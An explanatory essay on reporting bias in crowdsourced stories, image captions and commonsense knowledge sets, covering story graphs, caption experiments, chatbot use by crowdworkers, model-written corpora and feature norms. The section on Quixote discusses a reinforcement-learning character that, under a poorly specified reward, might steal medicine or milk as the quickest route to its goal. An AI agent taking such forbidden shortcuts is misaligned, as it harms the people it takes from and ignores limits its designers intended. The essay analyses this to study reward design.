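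When writers leave out one of two linked steps, the graph could end up wrong as well as shorter. Suppose half the writers mention only finding a table and the other half mention only sitting down. The counts would match those for a robber who escapes in half the stories and is caught in the rest, so the program could treat finding a table and sitting down as mutually exclusive. This risk is inferred from the method, and the restaurant graph that Li and colleagues published contains both events in the right order, so enough writers must have mentioned the two together.

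The graph for the movie date contains a similar, real case, in which it treats meeting at the theater and going home as mutually exclusive. Li explains that when John and Sally meet at the theater, they usually say goodbye there and the story ends, whereas writers tend to describe the trip home if John picked Sally up. Li counts this exclusion as correct, and it does describe how people tell the story. But people who meet at a theater also go home afterward, so the rule is wrong as a claim about the world. It arises because writers chose to end the story before the trip home.

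Differences in where stories started and stopped caused trouble more generally, because few stories covered the earliest and latest events. A related problem affects the program's measure of how typical an event is. In *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues propose using the share of stories that mention the event, and note that about 10 percent of the date stories include a kiss. In the earlier formula, that share is p × m, so it would equal the share of dates with a kiss only if writers always mentioned a kiss whenever it happened.

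Li also describes two alternatives that avoid the influence of storytelling habits, both with drawbacks. The Restaurant Game recorded what people did in a virtual restaurant, so it captured sitting down whether or not anyone thought it worth mentioning. But its designers had to build the restaurant and decide in advance which actions were possible. Another project asked people for highly detailed accounts of picture stories, including what caused what. After two hours of training, two of the ten participants couldn't finish the task, and four others agreed to do only the minimum.

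### Turning stories into rewards

Quixote uses the same kind of stories to control characters in a virtual world. It starts with Scheherazade's method and then arranges the possible plots in a branching tree. The character earns a reward for each action that takes it to the next event in the tree. It learns to act out one of the plots through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favor those that earn the most reward.

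Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested Quixote in *Learning from Stories*, using a simple world where a character has to bring home medicine. Each story event was worth ten points multiplied by the share of stories that mentioned it, so an event in 80 percent of stories earned eight points. The character lost one point for doing anything else. It went to a clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the medicine and went home. Harrison and colleagues note that a reward given only for bringing home the medicine might have led the character to steal.

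This scheme doesn't forbid stealing. A theft loses the character one point, like any other action outside the story, and the character avoids it only because buying earns more. Mark Riedl, one of Quixote's creators, told Science Friday that authors can't help putting their values into what the protagonist does, so that characters "don't steal, they stand in line". The stories therefore don't have to mention the prohibition, as long as they show the permitted behavior.

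The permitted behavior may also be too obvious to write down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* gives the example of a robot sent to buy milk, which might decide that stealing is the quickest way out of the store, whereas Quixote would learn to wait in line and pay. But paying is a standard example of what people leave out when they describe a shopping trip. If every writer left it out, the stories would go straight from picking up the milk to going home. The character would then lose one point per action whether it paid or stole, and would presumably do whichever was quicker.

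That is an inference from the reward rule, and the medicine experiment doesn't test it. Harrison and colleagues wrote the 213 stories themselves and matched nearly every event to an action the character could take. They had no crowd workers who might have left out paying because it seemed too obvious to mention.

A second experiment, in Harrison and Riedl's *Learning From Stories* (2016), comes closer. It used 60 of Li's crowdsourced stories about a bank robbery. Harrison and Riedl acknowledge that writers may skip steps they find obvious, but expect reinforcement learning to fill the gaps, since a character who has to be inside a store will learn to walk there first. Their program matched story events to available actions automatically but imperfectly. When it failed to match the teller taking money from the cash register, the characters learned to do this anyway.

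With a stricter matching rule, the program found no actions to match the events involving the police, so the characters learned to carry out a robbery in which the police never appear. The software caused these gaps, but gaps left by writers affect the rewards in a similar way. The characters can work out a missing step if they need it to reach the next event, such as getting the money out of the register. They have no reason to add a step they don't need, such as paying before they leave a store with milk.

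*Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* proposes learning values from stories because programmers can't list them all. The method works only for values that show up in what the characters do, so the instructions to writers are especially important. Li and colleagues asked for complete sequences, and their restaurant graph includes waiting in line and paying for the food. Stories that people write for their own reasons are less likely to contain these steps.

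### Stories nobody commissioned

Personal weblogs provide far more text than any of these projects could buy. One collection contains about 1.5 million personal stories. Wanzare and colleagues quote one of these stories, in which a group looks for somewhere to eat in Sham Shui Po, a district of Hong Kong. The first restaurant is full, so they choose another. The writer describes four dishes, including two kinds of tripe and calamari fried with rock salt and chili, and mentions beer and tea.

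The writer never mentions a waiter, menu or bill, or says that anyone found a table, sat down or ordered. The story covers what was particular to that evening, which is what most readers would want. A program trained on such stories would learn a lot about details like tripe but might not learn that restaurant customers pay.

Bloggers are also selective about which activities they describe. Wanzare and colleagues labeled 504 weblog stories using a list of 200 everyday activities. They found 387 sentences about eating in a restaurant and 325 about going on vacation, but only 34 about taking a bath and two about changing the batteries in an alarm. They had picked texts that seemed likely to involve one of their activities, so these figures don't give the proportions for weblogs in general, but people surely take baths more often than they go on vacation.

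Collecting more weblogs may not help much. Li and colleagues cite a project that tried to learn causes and effects from weblog stories, where increasing the number of stories from one million to ten million made no significant difference. This may be partly due to low mention rates and partly due to the difficulty of extracting information from informal writing. Mostafazadeh and colleagues gave up on weblogs because of that difficulty, and quoted a rambling post about a day in an art studio to illustrate it.

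Weblogs have the clear advantage that no researcher's instructions or examples influenced them. They show what people choose to tell each other, and a program meant to understand such stories has to be tested on them. Commissioned stories are better for learning the steps that weblogs leave out.

### Choices for a new collection

Someone planning a new collection has to decide who picks the topics. If writers do, the stories will be varied but tend to cover whatever seemed worth telling. If the collector assigns them, even baths and bus rides get a hundred stories each, but topics that weren't assigned get none. One compromise would be to take topics from a survey of how people spend their time, so that common activities appear often.

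For collecting ordinary steps, a minimum length is better than a maximum because writers have to fill space rather than select what to include, though some of the extra words will be about something else. Asking writers to address a reader who knows little, such as a child, is easy and may help, but a collector who introduces this together with a new length rule won't know which change worked. A small trial of a few hundred stories, changing one at a time, would show which did.

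Examples need particular care because they can influence every writer in the same direction. In the HappyDB trial, words from the samples turned up in the answers, while Li's example about tables and chairs did little to stop people from leaving things out. Examples may add their own content more easily than they change a general habit. A collector who needs examples can show different ones to different workers and include some in which nothing goes wrong.

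A cap on stories per writer limits the influence of any one person's habits, but it makes recruitment harder. With a limit of 50, ROCStories would have needed at least 986 writers, and many more if most stopped well before the limit, as they would have. Each new writer also has to pass the test and learn the rules. With or without a cap, the collector can store an anonymous writer ID with each story, so that later users can check whether a pattern comes from the whole crowd or from one person who wrote 3,057 stories.

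## Changing the instructions, and changing the writer

The story projects differed in topic, length, pay and instructions, so comparing them can't show what effect the instructions had. Photographs allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can give people different instructions for the same picture and check their captions against what it shows. Kamath and colleagues ran such a test in a study of four kinds of information that captions tend to lack: where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after the photo.

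They expected people to leave these out for Gricean reasons. "A cat left of a dog" implies that the position matters and leaves unclear whose left is meant, so most people would write "a cat and a dog". Writing "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six of them. Nobody looking at two pets would write that there are no parrots, and someone captioning a photo of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will fall.

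### What captions contain

Kamath and colleagues searched four large bodies of text. LAION-2B contains about two billion captions that website authors had attached to their images. COCO contains about a million captions that Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) bought on Mechanical Turk and described in *Microsoft COCO Captions*. The other two are the training texts of the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. GPT-4 wrote much of the text for LLaVA-1.5. The text for Molmo combines older academic datasets with PixMo, whose image descriptions people spoke aloud.

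The search used short lists of keywords, such as "under", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. Many matches were irrelevant, such as jeans under $25 and after-shave lotion, so the researchers checked 100 matches by hand for each kind of information in each body of text. The table gives the estimated percentage of texts that contain the information, with the raw keyword percentage in parentheses.

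| Text | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.7 (8.8) | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| COCO | 3.7 (3.7) | 10.4 (10.8) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 training text | 4.7 (5.8) | 6.0 (12.4) | 1.4 (5.2) | 0.6 (1.7) |
| Molmo training text | 2.2 (3.3) | 16.8 (28.8) | 3.2 (6.0) | 0.3 (2.9) |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent of LAION captions. But the 0.1 percent figure for spatial language is low partly because the search covered only four phrases: "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". The researchers left out plain "on" because on the web it usually occurs in phrases like "on sale". The search would also miss "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building", a sample caption that Chen and colleagues print, even though it states a position. Even 0.1 percent of two billion captions is two million,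 so a model trained on LAION is still trained on many examples.

The instructions account for some of the differences. COCO's workers had to describe "all the important parts of the scene" in at least eight words. They could not include unimportant details, a rule similar to ROCStories' ban on irrelevant ones, or describe anything that might have happened in the past or future. Temporal language is even rarer in COCO than on the web.

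Spatial and counting language is much more common in COCO than in LAION. Kamath and colleagues suggest that workers who weren't allowed to write about the past or future paid closer attention to the objects. The choice of pictures is at least as likely an explanation, because Chen and colleagues used a photo collection designed to show several objects together, while many web images show a single product for sale.

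### The same photographs with four sets of instructions

To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the pictures, Kamath and colleagues had workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, caption 100 random COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, with slight changes to the format. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) lists the seven questions in PixMo's set, which cover the objects and their counts, the positions of the objects, any text, the background, the style and color, the first impression and any "subtle details". Kamath and colleagues wrote the fourth set, which asks for all four kinds of information.

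Captions had to be at least eight words long, with no upper limit. Workers earned $15 per hour of estimated work. Those who took longer received a bonus, but they didn't know this in advance, so they still had a reason to be brief. The table shows how many captions out of 100 contained each kind of information.

| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
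|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The increases in negation and temporal language are far too large to be due to chance. COCO's ban on describing the past and future can't explain why its workers used so little temporal language, because PixMo's questions had no such ban and its workers used even less. People can easily supply this information but hardly ever do unless asked.

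The results for position and number are less clear. With 100 captions per set, a rise from 8 to 14 could easily be due to chance. The new instructions did no better than PixMo's on either, perhaps because writers had more to cover.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that asking people for one kind of information doesn't lead them to include other kinds. The temporal results support this, but the negation results don't fit as well. Negation appeared in 12 captions under PixMo's instructions and 2 under COCO's, even though none of PixMo's questions are about what is absent. That gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. PixMo's question about subtle details may have led people to mention things that were missing.

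A further test checked whether longer captions would be enough. Workers captioned 50 of the photographs under COCO's instructions, but with a minimum of 50 words. Ten of the captions (20 percent) contained spatial language and 25 (50 percent) contained counts, about double the rates for short captions. None contained negation or temporal language.

So length alone did about as well as PixMo's questions at eliciting positions and numbers. People who answer seven questions presumably write more, so part of the questions' effect may come from length. The same problem arises with InScript, which combined a child reader with a 150-word minimum. This objection doesn't apply to the rise in negation and temporal language.

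These instructions asked for the information outright, so the experiment doesn't show whether describing an ignorant reader would have worked. Another option is to change the question. For *Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions* (2022), workers used their knowledge of typical scenes to answer "Where is the picture taken?" for about 15,000 COCO photographs. The original captions mostly name objects, so the new question made workers state the setting, which caption writers had usually left for the reader to infer. Kamath and colleagues suggest giving the writer a situation, for example that the cat in the photo has just been adopted, so that there is a natural reason to say where it is or what happened before.

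### Do the missing words explain the models' mistakes?

Kamath and colleagues argue that vision-language models make mistakes about position, number, absence and time because captions so rarely mention them. They tested this by having models choose the right caption for a photograph. The choices included whether a mug was on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table, and whether a dog was about to catch a frisbee or had just caught it. In the negation test, three of the four captions denied something true, such as "a bear that is not white" for a white bear. The counting test used numbers from two to ten. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

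| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| People (estimate) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, did worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not". The version in the table was trained on LAION, where spatial language, temporal language and negation are very rare.

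The comparison between LLaVA and Molmo supports the argument less well. Molmo's training text contains more counting and negation than LLaVA's, and Molmo scored higher on both. But it contains less spatial and temporal language, and Molmo scored higher on those as well. Kamath and colleagues point out that Molmo also learned from object coordinates, which their search didn't count. The coordinates may explain the spatial score but not the temporal one.

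They also tested 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion captions. More training did not improve spatial or temporal scores, and the error rate on negation stayed at around 87 percent. Counting improved, but if the trend continued, reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The researchers acknowledge that these trends may not hold at much larger scales.

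Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either. The researchers infer that speakers of all languages leave out the same things, but a model's score is weak evidence of what people write. The counting score fell from 43.4 to 23.3, but the test images came from LAION, which may have given an advantage to the model trained on LAION's English captions.

CLIP's training method is another possible explanation. The model learns to match the images in a batch with their captions. If only one image in the batch shows a mug and a table, those two words are enough to find its caption, and the model can ignore "left". *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tested this by training 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images while varying the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation. Even when every caption stated one, the models told left from right no better than chance.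 The training set was tiny compared with LAION, and the paper cites other experiments in which similar models learned a little. But adding the missing words to the captions may not be enough for this type of model.

LLaVA and Molmo learn by predicting the words of a text, so they have to predict "left" whenever it occurs. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further to see whether more counting data would help. Their new instructions had produced counts in 39 percent of captions, so they prepared about 26,000 examples with the same share of counting. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4. The same amount of LLaVA's ordinary training data, with 6.9 percent counting, raised it only to 50.7.

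The gap of 3.7 points amounts to about 19 of the 507 test questions. The counting examples came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions, rather than from the new captions, and included 1,000 for each number from two to ten. Most of the counts in the captions that workers wrote for the experiment were of two objects. Those captions would have given the model far less practice with larger numbers, and none in answering "how many" questions like those in the test. The experiment shows that extra counting practice helps a little, but not that captions written under better instructions would do the same. The researchers say they lacked the resources to collect enough captions to find out.

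The models Kamath and colleagues tested are also old. The same scores appear in an earlier draft from about February 2025, so even the strongest models were from 2024. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models are nearly perfect on the benchmark the spatial test came from, and calls the basic ability largely solved.

Left and right still cause models more trouble than other spatial relations. On the harder test in *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 scored 76 percent on "left of" and 83 percent on "right of", compared with 93 percent on "in front of". *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) found that seven models were worse on average at recognizing "on" and "under" when "left" and "right" were also options, though one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, still scored near the maximum.

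Counting also remains difficult when there are many objects. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 75 percent of the photos with the fewest objects and 20 percent of those with the most. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 35 and 2.5 percent. This is consistent with reporting bias, since caption writers switch to "several" or "a group of" as numbers rise. However, larger groups are also harder to count.

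Better scores in newer models don't show whether captions were the problem, because developers have also added other kinds of data. The training data for *Molmo2* (2026) includes 130,000 images with counting questions from TallyQA and 220,000 images in which points mark the objects. A model can learn to count from these even if captions don't mention numbers. Kamath and colleagues have good evidence that people omit this information and will supply it on request, but much weaker evidence that the omission causes the models' mistakes.

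### Workers who use chatbots

New instructions may have a different effect if the worker pastes them into a chatbot. For their 2023 paper *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West reran a text summarization task on Mechanical Turk. Using keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers had used a language model. They warned that the task was unusually well suited to language models.

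Later measurements of AI use vary widely by platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged people who admitted using AI, or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8 percent of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that a few people were running many accounts.

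The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1 percent of submissions, and this share did not increase over time. Leaving out other chatbots would make the 1 percent figure too low, but choosing regular ChatGPT users probably made it too high for Prolific as a whole.

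An average across all kinds of tasks may understate how often workers use ChatGPT to write stories. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use it on longer and better-paid tasks, and a good story takes time to write. But *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) collected 456 written comments on Prolific, and detection software classified all of them as human-written.

Five percent of workers produced 64 percent of the assisted submissions, so limiting the number of stories per writer reduces the risk of AI assistance as well as the influence of one person's habits. Rejecting bad work afterward doesn't seem to deter AI use, since researchers paid for all 60 assisted submissions written under instructions that clearly prohibited it.

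The suspected AI answers that Xu and Malkin collected had a median length of 31 words, against 12 for the rest, covered four themes instead of one, and were more alike in meaning. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most people wrote "round" or "circle", while most suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", sometimes in a full sentence. A researcher testing a new instruction could mistake such answers for evidence that the instruction worked, because they are longer and mention more.

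COCO, ROCStories and InScript all came from Mechanical Turk before chatbots were available. Someone who repeated one of those projects there today, with the same instructions and pay, might mostly collect text written by language models.

### Stories and captions that models write

Some researchers have models write the whole corpus. Models learned from human text, so they may leave out the same things. When GPT-4 wrote training text for LLaVA, its instructions called for object counts and relative positions but not negation or temporal order, which remained rare. Kamath and colleagues also found many false statements, such as "left of" for an object on the right, so model-written text can contain errors as well as omissions.

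Machine-written captions can still be useful for training. *Molmo and PixMo* reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's captions of the PixMo images performed strongly. But the measures were a general captioning score and an average over 11 tests, so they could hide weaknesses in any one kind of information.

When models write the stories, the best-established problem is lack of variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike. Telling the models what to avoid or raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, made little difference. Using several models may not help much either, since *Echoes in AI* (2025) found that plot elements from one model's stories also appeared in another's.

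*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) gives an extreme example. Four models from different developers wrote 20,000 stories, and 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, which included character names, places and professions. The researchers could search the training data for one of the models, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later stage of training (about 4 percent) contained any of these words. So something in how the models learn or generate text makes a few choices far more common than they were in the data, and the pattern isn't reporting bias passed on from human writers.

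Sameness is especially harmful when a researcher combines many stories to fill gaps, as Li did with Scheherazade. Suppose each writer has a 5 percent chance of mentioning that a customer pays. If 60 people write independently, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If one model writes 60 nearly identical stories, the chance could be as low as 5 percent, because they will all mention it or all leave it out. Real models vary somewhat, but 60 machine-written stories are still less useful for filling gaps than 60 human ones.

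It is much less clear whether models state more obvious facts than people do. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a finding by Russell and colleagues that AI stories over-explain their themes and favor tidy plots with a single thread. But explaining a theme, such as that a character has learned to forgive, is different from mentioning an everyday detail, such as that she paid for lunch, and a tidy plot may leave less room for such details. The longer survey answers suggest that models say more in general, while the LLaVA captions suggest that they still leave out what nobody asked for. A direct test would give people and models the same everyday topics and word limits, then count the ordinary steps in each set of stories.

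### How to pilot a set of instructions

Someone planning a collection can run a small version of the caption experiment before paying for the full collection. The first step is to list the information the corpus needs, such as the steps of a bus ride or the positions of objects. The list is best made before reading any of the new texts, so that what writers mention doesn't influence it.

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) shows how this can work for a picture. Annotators collected 24 candidate details in a photo, then selected five: a woman, a baby, the woman holding the baby, a white signed surface and a marker. The caption stated four of these, so it scored 0.8. The score depends heavily on which details are selected, since the caption might have scored much lower against all 24. Every version of the instructions therefore has to be scored against the same list.

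The next step is to collect small batches of texts using different versions of the instructions, with the same pictures or topics in each batch and workers assigned at random. One batch should use the old instructions with a higher minimum length, to show how much of any improvement comes from length alone. About a dozen texts per version would usually be enough to detect a change as large as the rise in temporal language from 2 to 44 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 16 percent requires about 250 texts per version.

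Keyword searches can speed up the counting, but someone has to check a sample by hand for irrelevant matches and false statements. If nobody has labeled the pictures, agreement between writers is a rough substitute for labels. Chen and colleagues show that if writers never mention absent objects, and each independently mentions a present object with probability m, then m equals the chance that a second writer mentions the object given that the first one did. They found high values for nouns such as "elephant" and low ones for adjectives such as "bright".

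This estimate is too high when an object is prominent in some pictures and not in others. Suppose writers mention a chair 90 percent of the time in half the pictures that contain one and 10 percent of the time in the other half. The true average is 50 percent, but the method gives 82 percent, because most of the captions that mention a chair come from the first half. The method also gives no estimate for things that nobody mentions.

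The collector also needs to check whether the text still sounds natural. Instructions that demand a negation in every caption may produce statements as pointless as the one about the parrots. Readers can rate a mixed sample without knowing which instructions produced which text, and the collector can look for stock phrases that many writers copied from the instructions. How natural the text must be depends on the purpose, as it did with InScript.

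To keep chatbot-written answers out of the results, Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, giving explicit instructions about AI and asking people whether they used it. Blocking copy and paste is riskier. On Mechanical Turk it seemed to reduce AI use, but 29 percent of the responses collected that way were worthless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy.

If the instructions don't elicit the needed information, the collector can revise them and run another batch. Adding requirements and asking a new question, such as where the picture was taken, are both worth trying, since a question can bring out missing information without making the writer work through a checklist.

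## Asking people directly for commonsense facts

Some projects ask people to write down what everybody knows, without using a story or a picture. This should remove the usual reason for leaving out obvious facts, since those are what the researcher wants. But people still have to choose which obvious facts to write, and the format of the question strongly affects that choice.

### Statements from volunteers

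Open Mind Common Sense, a website at the MIT Media Lab, began collecting facts from volunteers in 2000. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) reports that about 8,000 people had contributed some 400,000 pieces of knowledge. They wrote in plain English because Singh didn't expect ordinary people to learn a formal logical language.

The site offered about 25 activities. In one, volunteers read "Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor" and added any knowledge that seemed relevant. They wrote that Bob was feeling sick, that people with colds sneeze and that the doctor wore a stethoscope, which few storytellers would mention. In others, they filled in blanks about things such as what a hammer is for or where you might find a bed.

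Software can easily process the completed blanks, but Singh worried that blanks alone would capture only a tiny fraction of what people could express, so the site also accepted free text. The choice of activities still shaped the contents. For example, an activity about smells would have produced more facts about smells. Singh sorted the statements by sentence pattern and found that scripts and plans made up 14.4 percent, causes and functions 11.9 percent and locations about 10 percent. Many of these patterns came from the site's own blanks, so the percentages are a poor measure of how much of everyday knowledge concerns locations.

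Volunteers also interpreted the request in different ways. Vanderwende (2005), in *Volunteers Created the Web*, cites an early evaluation in which judges classed about 47 percent of the statements as general, such as "Birds often make nests out of grass," and 16 percent as specific facts, such as "Eritrea is part of Africa," which many adults don't know. These figures describe the kind of statement, so the rest were not necessarily false.

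Vanderwende objected that nobody had defined common sense well enough to evaluate it. "Dew is wet" counted as general, but it is true by definition, whereas the statement about nests has exceptions, since birds also use mud and string. Vanderwende used a program to turn phrases from dictionary definitions into statements such as "Some birds walk in the water". On a five-point scale, these scored higher than the volunteers' statements for truth (4.83 versus 4.28) but lower for generality (2.4 versus 3.26). Only one judge rated the dictionary statements, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that volunteers supplied more general knowledge than a dictionary does.

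Vanderwende also proposed using web counts to measure how important a fact is. Of the pages that contained "bird", 13.9 percent also contained "fly" and 0.2 percent contained "molt". By this measure flying is about 65 times as important as molting, though all birds molt and some can't fly. The measure may be a fair guide to what people think of first, but using it to decide which facts to keep would bring back the reporting bias that asking volunteers was supposed to avoid.

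ConceptNet, first released in 2004, turned the volunteers' sentences into a network. "A dog has a tail" became a link labeled HasA from "dog" to "tail". *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 8 million entries and 21 million links, with 36 core types of link. 18.1 million of the links come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that volunteers write, so the network's size is a poor guide to how much common sense it contains. Speer and colleagues attribute much of ConceptNet's character to the Open Mind statements and to games designed to collect common knowledge.

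It can be hard to tell whether ConceptNet lacks a fact or has it under another entry. The entries are ordinary words and phrases, and *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (2021) points out that this produces a huge number of entries with few links between them. In version 5.5, for example, "drive" and "driving" are separate entries, so a fact about one may be missing from the other.

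The games introduced their own bias. In Verbosity, one player described a secret word by completing sentences, and a partner tried to guess it. "It has a shell" is a better clue for a turtle than "it has a head", so players had good reason to leave out features that turtles share with other animals.

### Lists of properties

Psychologists have found much the same pattern in people who aren't playing a game. They collect feature norms, which are lists of the properties that people produce when asked to describe a concept. The most widely used English set, by Ken McRae and colleagues, covers 541 living and nonliving things. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) describes a newer set of 638 words. The researchers gave each word to 30 people and asked for at least five properties. The table shows some of the results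 for "turtle", before the researchers merged synonyms by hand.

| Property | People who listed it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has a shell | 23 |
| Is green | 8 |
| Is slow | 7 |
| Has four legs | 5 |
| Has a tail | 4 |
| Eats | 3 |
| Has a head | 2 |

Even the two people counted as saying that a turtle has a head wrote that it has a small head, which the software split into two properties. All turtles eat, so p is one, but m is about 10 percent even when people are asked what turtles are like. Murphy notes that people generally don't list internal parts such as hearts, kidneys, wires and gears, so they probably mention spleens no more often in feature norms than on the web.

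McRae and colleagues recognized this bias. According to *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian* (Kremer and Baroni, 2010), they thought people favored distinguishing properties either because they took that to be the task or because those properties stand out in their minds. McRae's group considered the bias a strength, since very general properties do little to help people identify things or understand language. That is reasonable for a study of how people recognize things, but leaving out general facts, such as that turtles eat, is a serious gap in data meant to give a program common sense.

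Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, appeal to Grice to explain the omissions. They argue that people describe a thing by implicitly comparing it with others at the same level of generality. A trunk distinguishes a tree from a bush, so people list it for "tree", but all trees have trunks, so for "pine tree" they list needles. An ordinary part is still worth mentioning when something about it is distinctive. When students described specific kinds of plant and animal, they qualified 34 percent of the parts they named, for example by writing "white petals" instead of "petals". For broader kinds, such as flowers and birds, they qualified only 10 percent.

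*Principled connections guide semantic feature production* offers a different account of why people often recall that scissors cut but tend not to recall that they have handles. It proposes that people first recall the features they connect with the kind itself, which they would expect of any normal example. The scissors fit this account a little better, because cutting doesn't set them apart from knives. The turtle's shell fits both. On either account, people will leave out properties that are both widely shared and incidental.

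Asking people to write for an ignorant reader doesn't obviously help. Kremer and Baroni asked 142 high school students in Bolzano, Italy, to describe 50 objects to alien visitors who knew every word of the language except one. The students had a minute per object and wrote about five phrases each. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how the alien scenario affected the descriptions. But a visitor who knows all the other words mainly needs help picking out the right object, which is again a reason to give distinguishing properties.

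Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Kremer and Baroni's examples are where a door handle is attached and how a particular animal moves. People may know these things but leave them out because a short phrase can't convey them.

Researchers' later decisions add to the gaps. McRae's norms include a property only if at least five of 30 people listed it, which would remove the turtle's tail, head and eating from the counts above. Devereux and colleagues kept any property that at least two people listed. They also noticed that the dandelion was the only flower in McRae's set, which made being a flower look unique to dandelions, so they added buttercups, daisies and other flowers.

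For the 415 concepts in both sets, the number of properties per concept correlated at only 0.35 between the sets, even with the same cutoff. The two groups agreed much more on which concepts resemble each other. Feature norms are therefore more reliable for comparing concepts than for deciding what is true of any one of them, and a property's absence from a list is very weak evidence that the concept lacks it.

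### Producing a fact and judging one

People can usually confirm a fact they didn't think to list. In Tversky and Hemenway's study, one group of students listed properties, and another group judged whether each property was true of each category. The judges added back many parts that the first group had left out. Tversky and Hemenway conclude that people know pine trees have trunks, even though the words "pine tree" don't bring trunks to mind.

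Judges could consider the trunk only because other students had listed it for "tree". They can't restore a property that nobody listed for any concept. Students never wrote that objects contain molecules, for example, so judges were never asked about it. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) gives similar examples for tigers, which have DNA, can breathe and are alive. Some of these properties would appear on a list for another concept, but a researcher may have to think of the rest.

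Judging also takes far more questions. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) collected properties on Mechanical Turk and kept about 8,200 of them. Checking every property against every concept takes about 6.5 million judgments, which would take people roughly 9,000 hours at five seconds each.

The researchers used language models instead. They first compared several models and strategies with human judgments on a random sample of pairs, then applied the best strategy to the full set. This can add many facts that people leave out. Most people list a long neck for giraffes and swans but for few other things, whereas this method checks every animal for a long neck.

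A model's mistakes can be systematic, so checking a sample by hand is still important. *Human-machine cooperation for semantic feature listing* (2023) describes a way to reduce these mistakes. A language model answers true-or-false questions about a new concept, and a statistical model then adjusts the answers using patterns in existing human norms. If the language model answered that a new bird had wings, feathers and a beak but didn't lay eggs, the patterns for other birds would suggest that the last answer was wrong. But such a method may also change correct answers about genuine exceptions.

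The form of the question also matters. A person can truthfully answer yes to both "Do birds fly?" and "Do birds molt?", though only the second is true of all birds. Asking how many birds out of a hundred can fly gives an estimate of p, or at least of what people believe p to be. A count of volunteered statements can't provide that estimate on its own.

### Questions about events

Structured prompts fall between an open request and a yes-or-no question. The researcher chooses the event and the kind of fact, and the worker supplies the answer. The best-known example is ATOMIC (2019). Its builders gathered about 24,000 event phrases from stories, weblogs, books and a list of idioms, and replaced the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY". Workers then answered nine kinds of question in their own words.

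| Relation | What it covers | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why X does it | X pays Y a compliment | X wanted to be nice |
| xNeed | What X must do first | X makes Y's coffee | X needs to put the coffee in the filter |
| xAttr | What X is like | X pays Y a compliment | X is caring |
| xEffect | What happens to X | X makes Y's coffee | X gets thanked |
| xWant | What X wants next | X calls the police | X wants to explain everything to the police |
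| xReact | How X feels | X pays Y a compliment | X will feel good |
| oEffect | What happens to others | X pays Y a compliment | Y will smile |
| oWant | What others want next | X calls the police | Others want to dispatch some officers |
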